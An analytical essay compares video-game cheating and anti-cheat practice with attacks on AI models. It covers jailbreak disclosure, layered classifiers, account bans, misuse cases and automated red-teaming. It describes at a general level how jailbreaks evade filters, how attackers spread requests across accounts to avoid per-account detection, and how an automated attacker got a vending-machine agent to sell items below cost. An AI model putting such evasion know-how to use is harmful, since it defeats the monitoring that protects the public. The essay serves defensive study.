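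The last row helps explain why professionals rarely sell exploits. When SecurityWeek asked Melo about selling on the dark web, Melo said it would make no sense to risk a career and reputation for quick money. A contest that leads to a job can therefore continue to discourage selling after the prize money is spent.

Bounties compete less well with cheat subscriptions. A seller with 1,000 customers paying $50 a month takes in $50,000, so even a $100,000 bounty would match only two months' sales. Jailbreaks are harder to sell this way because a buyer who receives the text can share it. Sellers can avoid this by hiding the prompt and selling access to a model that already has it. Shen and colleagues found that people began to offer jailbreaks bundled with models on websites in 2023, which looks a lot like a cheat subscription.

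### Does publishing speed up repair or misuse?

Publishing an exploit tells the company and potential attackers at the same time. It does more harm than good if the number of people using the exploit grows by a larger factor than the time until the fix shrinks. Suppose ten people would have used a secret jailbreak for 200 days, for a total of 2,000 days of use. If publication leads 1,000 people to use it but the company fixes it in ten days, the total is 10,000.

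Some evidence suggests that companies learn from what people publish. When Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks from the main families on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, 71% of them worked less than a tenth of the time. Anthropic has asked people to report universal jailbreaks they see on public forums, at least those concerning biological weapons. In games, the anti-cheat software BattlEye blocked a faulty Gigabyte driver after the driver appeared on a cheat forum.

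But publishing an exploit doesn't guarantee a quick or thorough fix. One of the most effective jailbreaks in the 2023 collection had been online for over 240 days. After the November update, the best jailbreaks still worked 48% of the time, and changing a tenth of their words raised this to 86%. Nanna Inie told Dolan (*LLM red teamers*, 2025) that the wording of an attack soon goes out of date but the strategy behind it usually carries over. So if a company blocks only the published wording, attackers can usually still use the strategy.

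Published jailbreaks also spread. The larger families that Shen and colleagues tracked reached seven sources on average and stayed in circulation for 208 days. People wrote most of them for ChatGPT, but the best one succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2. Even if OpenAI had fixed its model before publication, people could still have used the jailbreaks on other companies' models. With an open-weight model, publishing a jailbreak mainly helps by warning people who are about to use the model.

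Private reports have the opposite weakness: a company can fail to act on them, as CCP did in *EVE*. Piao and colleagues cite researchers who warned several companies about the same flaw in their language software. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time. Expecting publication gives a company a reason to fix a flaw quickly.

In June 2026 a private report had far larger consequences than most public ones. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government restricted foreigners' access on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough,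 so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

During those 19 days Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The repair was fast, but the problem was probably minor. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that almost 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse its decision, warning that it weakened American defences. Researchers who see a report lead to a worldwide shutdown may be less willing to report what they find.

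One problem was that nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the restriction on cyberattacks as broken, while Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks reported so far to be minor.

Anthropic has since opened a channel on HackerOne for reports of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and drafted a scale for rating them. It proposes to score each one on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find out about it. A public jailbreak would get the full score for how easily attackers can find out about it, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential would get zero.

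This is a fair measure of immediate danger, but if Anthropic uses the score to decide what to fix first, a researcher whose private report goes unanswered could raise its priority by publishing it. A fixed deadline, after which the researcher may publish even if the company hasn't fixed the problem, would put pressure on the company before attackers learn of the exploit. It would suit hosted models best, because their providers can fix every copy before the deadline.

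## Can the company that hosts a model see and stop its attackers?

Every request to a hosted model, including every failed attack, passes through the provider's servers. This is the best reason to expect AI companies to do better than game companies at stopping attackers, and they have already made jailbreaks much harder for a few dangerous subjects. But it is difficult to recognise an attacker among millions of honest users, and banned users often return with new accounts.

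### From refusal to ban

An attacker has to get past several defences. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, separate programs trained to tell harmful text from harmless, check what the user writes and what the model answers. Some newer classifiers examine the model's internal activity instead. Afterwards, automated tools and human investigators look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, and the company can restrict or ban the account, or demand proof of identity. Developers use what the investigators learn to build the next version of the classifiers. Because the company runs every copy of the model, a repair reaches all users at once.

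Each layer of defense reduces the share of attacks that get through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own training fell from 41% to 8.5%. If a classifier then missed 5% of those, about 0.4% of the attacks would get through both layers. Real attackers will probably succeed more often than that, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the classifier.

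A company can also match its response to the strength of its evidence. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detect a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. OpenAI is more cautious with accounts it considers risky. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms, Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards.

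Two forms are useful because a classifier has only text to work from. A security professional testing a client's network does many of the same things as a criminal breaking into it. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and who authorised it. It expects to block requests for this kind of work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

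Anthropic calls its system "constitutional classifiers" because the training starts from a written list of rules, or constitution. The rules might permit explaining school chemistry and forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Anthropic then rewords and translates these examples, disguises them with known jailbreak techniques, and trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, it can change the rules and generate new examples.

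One classifier checks the user's request. Another scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When Anthropic required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six.

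Anthropic discovered that a programming error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, which made one report look like a success at first. The classifier had worked, but the software around it stopped the answer too late, which is the kind of fault that glitch hunters find in games.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which blocked over 95% of jailbreaks that were not in its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%. The new version raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation. When Anthropic opened a defence of this kind to the public in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak, even though earlier testers had found none in thousands of hours.

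In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that works in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. This takes about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody got detailed answers to all of the target questions.

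### Ten thousand malicious requests in 100 million

False alarms are an even bigger problem here than in anti-cheat if malicious requests are rarer than cheaters. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests, of which 10,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It catches 9,900 attacks but also flags 99,990 harmless requests, so only 9% of the roughly 110,000 flags are correct. If a person needed five minutes to review each flag, reviewing them all would take over 9,000 hours.

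Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000 refusals in 100 million requests. If 10,000 of the requests were malicious and the system refused all of them, 80% of its refusals would still go to honest people. These results depend heavily on the true number of malicious requests, which outsiders don't know. If there were 100,000, about half of the first detector's flags would be correct.

A false alarm does little harm to an honest user if a weaker model answers instead, so companies can set such a filter to be strict, but they need better evidence to ban a user. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

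A detector that is wrong about 91% of the single requests it flags can still identify attackers almost perfectly if the company counts flags per account. Suppose the 100 million requests come from a million accounts that send 100 each, and all the malicious ones come from 100 of those accounts. If the company investigates only accounts with at least five flags, it will find all 100 attackers, with about a 7% chance of investigating any honest account.

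This depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that false alarms fall on honest users at random, but a virologist or a security tester will set off the detector repeatedly. The second is that each attacker uses one account. If every attacker spread 100 requests evenly over 50 accounts, no malicious account would have more than two flags.

### What bans achieved

Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. The total is a poor guide to how many attackers stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more useful here because it describes what happened after the ban in a few of the operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

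In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the network that relayed the traffic. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The classifier seems to have had a more lasting effect than the ban, since the platform's developer started sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

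The largest case involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba used over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to collect Claude's reasoning and train its own models on it. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. That is more than anyone would type by hand, but many legitimate businesses run software that sends this many requests. Heavy ordinary use may have helped hide the campaign, much as growing demand hid the starbase exploit in *EVE Online*.

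Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it does not serve. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, as they do in South Korean games. But one criminal group in the report had automated opening verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, so these checks won't stop everyone.

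Identity checks are even less useful against stolen access. Companies that build software on Claude identify themselves with an API key, which works like a password. One political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, and members of an extortion gang used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Their requests appeared to come from the keys' real owners, who would have passed any identity check.

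#### How long misuse goes unnoticed

These periods show how long the misuse lasted, but it may have gone unnoticed for less time. Anthropic seldom says when it first became suspicious, and investigators may have reason to watch an account before closing it. In at least one case, outsiders noticed first. A tip from a group that investigates Russian influence led Anthropic to the account of a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station every day.

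Some misuse is hard to recognise because each request looks harmless. A buyer for a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotations. These are routine office tasks, but the overall pattern pointed to an attempt to get round European export controls. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run over 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role-play.

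Privacy commitments make such patterns harder to see, because some customers use services that keep no record of what they send. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can later compare it with the same customer's earlier requests. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require retaining some data and vetting users and their institutions. The burden would fall mostly on honest customers, as it does with anti-cheat software that scans players' computers.

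Logs are most useful when somebody already knows what to look for. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, public information. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards. No game company could check a claim about an offline game in this way, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the result.

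The threat report is similarly limited, because it can describe only the operations that Anthropic caught. Apart from one case of distillation, it reports no misuse involving Fable or the even more restricted Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but Anthropic may also have missed people who got past those safeguards. Fable 5 was also available for only about two months of the period the report covers.

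### From ten minutes to seven hours

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much work its experts need to break a model's safeguards. In December 2025, it reported a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, one of its researchers said a universal jailbreak took about ten minutes for one model and seven hours for the other. AISI also found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

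The improvement was narrow. According to the talk, companies had concentrated on a few kinds of request, so a jailbreak for biological misuse could take five hours while one for other harmful content took ten minutes. Results also varied by company, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

AISI published a newer figure in spring 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Because this test covered a different subject from the biology figures, the six-hour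 result isn't evidence that progress had stopped or that there had been another 40-fold improvement.

Hours of expert work are also hard to interpret. Experts get faster with practice and can reuse parts of old attacks, so defences may have improved even if newer models take just as long to break. Automation can have the opposite effect, making expert hours overstate how strong the defences are. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

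For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tried to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, which is in the same range as a month's subscription to an expensive game cheat. FAR.AI did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests. Both may still be breakable, but the results show that companies selling competing products in the same month can differ greatly in how well they protect them.

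### Models with no host to watch them

The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this monitoring, banning or repair, so it has to put any safeguards in place before release. The AISI researcher estimated that such models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking skills of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%. The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and patient problem-solving, so a developer probably can't remove much more hacking skill without making the model worse at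 the work its customers want.

Dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate out in biology, since a model can be good at most of the field without having seen data on dangerous viruses. In October 2026 AISI reported that leaving dangerous data out of the training of open-weight protein models was effective and did little harm to their other abilities. But the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which weakens the case for data filtering as the one safeguard that users can't easily undo.

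A model's size offers a little protection against attackers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) says that Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people will therefore use it through a company that runs it for them, and that company could keep logs and ban users. But attackers can choose the company that checks least, and well-funded attackers can rent the hardware and run the model themselves.

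Open-weight models also limit how long a host's safeguards matter. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a company blocks criminals from using a closed model's new hacking ability, they may be able to download an open model with a similar ability about half a year later.

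Hosted models may be helping to close that gap. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of training their models on Claude's answers, and says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copies. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making this accusation. If the accusation is true, a host has to worry about harmless answers as well as harmful ones, because a model trained on enough harmless answers can acquire the general skill needed to produce harmful ones.

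### How closely this follows anti-cheat

The evidence so far fits the first half of the anti-cheat pattern, in which stronger defences make attacks take more time or money. The time AISI needed for an attack rose on the subjects companies had worked on and stayed low on others. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation between anti-cheat strength and cheat prices. But there are far fewer measurements for AI models, and most come from experts testing with the companies' cooperation, whereas the cheat prices came from a real market.

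Users can also split the cost of a jailbreak, as they do with cheats. If an expert charged $200 an hour, a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop would cost 100 people $14 each. Rapid repair matters because a provider that notices the shared jailbreak and blocks it within a day makes the group pay again, as Riot does to cheat makers.

AI companies are worse off than Riot in one respect, because they can't delay enforcement to hide their detection. Riot's delayed bans spoil a few games, but an AI company that let a dangerous answer through would allow what it was trying to prevent. It has to block at once, and attackers learn from each block. One of the AI developers in Anthropic's threat report sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked. But the provider can see this kind of search happening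 and ban the account before the search finishes.

The evidence for the second half of the pattern, that higher costs reduce the number of attacks, is much weaker. A cheap cheat for *Counter-Strike 2* is useless to someone who wants to win at *Valorant*, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use any model that is good enough. If two companies raise the cost of breaking such models to $10,000 and a third leaves its own at $300, the attacker pays $300. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

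Driving attackers to a weaker model still does some good if that model can't do the job. Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the better models, so the researcher had used two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged that those models had given mostly clerical help. This benefit shrinks as the cheapest poorly guarded models improve, so a company that protects only its newest model will eventually be guarding abilities that people can get elsewhere.

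## Does automated search make the record of human players obsolete?

People found most of the game exploits described so far by hand. AI models can now search for weaknesses in games, in ordinary software and in other AI models, and on some tasks they already find more than people do. The pace of players' discoveries is therefore a poor guide to how quickly attackers will find exploits in AI models. The record's lessons about money, bans and limits on losses should stay useful for longer, because they depend much less on the search method.

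### What tools did for speedrunners

Tool-assisted speedruns automate the execution of an exploit much more than the search for one. Forward and colleagues describe a demonstration in which prepared inputs reprogrammed *Super Mario World* as it ran, turning it into Nintendo's 2015 game *Super Mario Maker*. People had worked out the inputs, and software entered them more precisely than any person could.

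Forward and colleagues name two standard automated bug-finding methods that glitch hunters seldom use. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for failures. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would bring the program to a particular point in its code.

Fuzzing needs an automatic sign that something has gone wrong. In most software that sign can be a crash, but a glitch usually leaves the game running. A program can't tell that Mario has passed through a locked door unless somebody has specified which doors should stop him. This may be why glitch hunters prefer to watch the screen themselves. If so, some glitches may have stayed hidden for decades because the search was slow rather than because they were especially hard to find.

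### AI agents that test games

A language model can compare a quest's description with what happens in the game and flag differences. *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this on 30 small games containing 124 known bugs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 48% of them.

In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe a newer test at Riot Games. They used an unpublished role-playing game, so the models couldn't have read about it in training. They prepared 48 quests, each in a clean version and a version with a planted bug. One bug made a necessary item appear 0.5% of the time instead of 50%. They told the agent only who gave out the quest and where to start. It then played for up to 45 minutes and reported anything that seemed wrong. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs. Astra also found 11 bugs that nobody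 had planted, and none of its 67 reports was clearly false.

Unlike players, these agents received direct reports from Riot's tools on what was nearby and whether each action had worked. They were also trying to finish quests, and an exploit such as *Habitat*'s underpriced dolls does not block anyone's progress. The test is therefore better evidence that developers can remove ordinary faults before release than that agents can replace glitch hunters.

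Automation also helps developers check that each new version of a game still works. After an agent finishes a quest, another model can turn its route into a script that runs without any AI. The script for one complete playthrough ran in 7.6 minutes. Even with a model playing, a full run cost a median of $0.69 on one of the cheaper models.

### Scripts against people on Crucible

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI models, often by extracting a secret the model has been told to protect. Its owner, the security company Dreadnode, compared manual attacks with automated ones in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

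Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but most users made many attempts. If each user's work on one challenge is counted as one case, users solved 69.5% of the cases where they used some automation and 47.6% of the cases where they worked entirely by hand. They used automation in 347 cases, or about 5%.

The gap may reflect persistence as much as automation. Someone who gave up after three attempts counts as a manual failure, whereas people who write a program have usually decided to keep going. The researchers also began by labelling sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, which builds persistence into the comparison. However, people tended to automate the harder challenges, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

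The choice of which challenges to automate also affects the solution times. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, but people have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a minute.

Automation clearly raised the number of attempts per session, though probably by less than the study suggests. Mulla and colleagues give averages of 8 attempts for a manual session and 472.5 for an automated one. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for the whole site. If the manual average is correct, the automated average was at most about 72, which is still nine times as high.

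Automation sometimes succeeded by making more attempts than most people would. One automated session failed 613 times before a chatbot revealed a protected database table. On another challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth attempt by thinking of an unusual way to ask. Automation helped little on the hardest challenge, on which users made 55,201 attempts. About 6% of the people who automated it succeeded, compared with 4% of the others, but only about 16 people automated it.

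### From 2025 to 2026

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested much stronger automated attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them over 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing a fixed list of known attacks or a weak search. For one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with such a list to 96% with the adapted attacks.

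The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the contestants because it sets one search program against the best result from the whole group. But when the program attacked a filter, it could see the filter's confidence scores, an advantage real attackers seldom have.

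Some defences made successful attacks much rarer without stopping them. One cut the contestants' success rate against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% of submissions to 0.4%.

By July 2026 automated search had overtaken people on at least one kind of task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. In training, GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defending models earned one for resisting and completing their original task. OpenAI then tried it on a copy of the prompt-injection competition that Gray Swan had run for people. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts for either side, so GPT-Red may have won partly by trying more often.

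GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. Like a glitch hunter using an emulator, GPT-Red could make its failed attempts on a private copy.

Other results from this period support the same conclusion. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the leading models solved up to 61% of 70 red-teaming challenges and were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on difficult ones.

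An ordinary hacking contest shows the difference in speed. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that their company's agent entered a 48-hour contest with over 1,200 teams and led after seven hours. It scored nothing after about the 20th hour, the company paused it at the 24th, and it finished sixth. The agent had quickly solved the easier problems and then run out of ones it could solve. Newer models would probably get further before running out.

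#### Explaining an attack

In 2024, *Ocarina of Time* players used a crash they had known about for seven years to set a record, once somebody could explain it. AI attackers also benefit from explanations. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack coding agents and record why each successful attack worked, what conditions it needed and what evidence would disprove the explanation.

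On new tasks, with one attempt at each, the resulting attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best earlier automated method. Attacks that came with the test tasks averaged about 37%, so the earlier methods had done worse than reusing old attacks. Without the part that criticised its explanations, the system found almost as many attacks during the search, but its success on new tasks fell by nearly 18 percentage points. The attackers ran on stronger models than their targets, so the absolute rates are less informative than the comparison between methods.

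People may still find exploits that automated search misses. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new contest offers $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the prompt-injection competition. A good test would be to have a human team and an automated system attack the same model separately, then count the exploits that only the people found.

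### Cheats and detectors that learn

Cheat makers use automation differently. Pixelbots find opponents from the picture on the screen, and machine learning can also disguise a cheat. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who trained an aimbot in 2022 to imitate how people aim. Other researchers have trained detectors to recognise what a cheat draws on a player's screen, or to judge suspicious play as a human expert would.

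Park and colleagues, from the South Korean game company Krafton and the university KAIST, studied what happens when the cheater and the detector both learn. They simulated a wallhack in two very simple games. In one, a character collects items on a grid of 121 squares. An honest player sees only the nine squares in front of the character, while the cheater sees the whole grid. The other is blackjack, in which the cheater sees every card. A detector uses the record of each game to estimate the probability that the player cheated. The researchers trained the cheater to score well while keeping that estimate low, and varied the penalty for looking suspicious.

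When the detector stayed fixed, the cheater learned to evade it. When the detector was retrained alongside the cheater, the cheater gained less at any given level of suspicion. With a low penalty, the detector ended up better than it started because it had seen more varied cheating. With a high penalty, the cheater took slower, less direct routes, and the retrained detector did little better than guessing.

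Even a weak detector had some value. When the cheater was so discreet that the detector, shown one cheater and one honest player, would pick out the cheater only 60% of the time, the cheater kept about 30% to 40% of the advantage that open cheating would have brought and lost the rest because it had to look honest.

The simulation probably makes evasion look too easy, because the cheater learned the detector's exact estimate after every game. Real cheaters learn only whether they have been banned, and Riot sometimes delays bans so that cheaters learn less from them. Withholding feedback helps a defender more when attackers rely more on automated learning.

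### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Finding a flaw quickly helps defenders only if they can also repair it quickly. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

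By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), so the defenders seem to have done better than many had feared. But five days is a short time, and some intruders may have stayed hidden. Some of the protection also came from closing off websites, which had drawbacks.

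A simple model shows why faster search could still favour attackers. Suppose attackers find a given flaw at an average rate of *a* per day, defenders find it at a rate of *d*, and a repair takes *r* days to reach users. The chance that the repair arrives before attackers find the flaw is *d*/(*a* + *d*) × *e*^(−*ar*). The first factor is the chance that defenders find the flaw first, and the second is the chance that attackers don't find it during those *r* days.

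| Case | *a* | *d* | *r* | Repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow search | 0.01 | 0.03 | 30 days | 56% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 0.1 | 0.3 | 30 days | 4% |
| Repair is also ten times faster | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 days | 56% |

Defenders have a 75% chance of finding the flaw first in all three cases, but this hardly helps them in the second. The model understates the risk to defenders in one way, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was before many users have installed it.

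For a hosted AI model, *r* is little more than the time the company needs to develop the repair. PHP's developers also have to wait for the owners of millions of websites to install a repair. For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, *r* is infinite, so faster search helps attackers most against those copies.

### What automation leaves alone

Automation lets each attacker make more attempts and makes each one quicker. Once somebody has built the tool, others need less skill to attack, as has long been true of cheat subscriptions. This should bring in people who would never have spent an afternoon on a jailbreak. But automation doesn't change what a successful attack is worth. Someone who uses a program to find a duplication exploit in an MMO still needs a buyer for the gold and still has reason to keep the method secret.

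Limits outside the model work as well against an automated attacker as against a human one. A checkout that refused sales below cost would have protected Claudius from the journalists, and it would also have blocked the sale of GPT-Red's $100 item for $0.50.

Automated search can also be easier to notice. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated attack that beat an Anthropic defence which human testers had fully beaten only once in over 3,700 hours. The attack took months to develop and used about 660,000 requests, on accounts exempt from bans. If half of those requests had been flagged and the host had banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would have needed about 3,300 accounts. Most people could not get that many, but the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba had nearly 5,000 in a single pool.

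A host loses this advantage when attackers practise elsewhere, on an open-weight model or a simulation. Automated attacks that transfer well therefore threaten hosted models more than attacks that need hundreds of thousands of requests to the target.

### How to tell whether defenders gain more

Defenders already use the same tools. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. An earlier kind of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Mao and colleagues used their explanations to repair the conditions that attacks depended on, which cut the attacks' success rate on one set of tasks by 41 percentage points. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil, an Anthropic system that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks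 and design better safeguards.

These results show that defenders can stop the attacks their own tools find. The Go program KataGo also learned to beat its old attackers, and then lost to newly trained ones. A more convincing test would give an independent team the same computing power for each new model and have it train an attacker from scratch. Defenders would be gaining if a reliable attack kept taking more resources while the defence did not.

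For software such as PHP, the useful measurements are how many serious flaws the owners or friendly researchers find before attackers do, and how many systems are still vulnerable when attacks begin. Counting the flaws that AI finds would not show whether defenders or attackers gain more, since faster search helps both.

Defenders may temporarily have better tools than attackers, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself and the leading open-weight models are some months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If hosted models still resist attack after anyone can download an attacker as good as GPT-Red, defenders will have used that lead to make lasting repairs.
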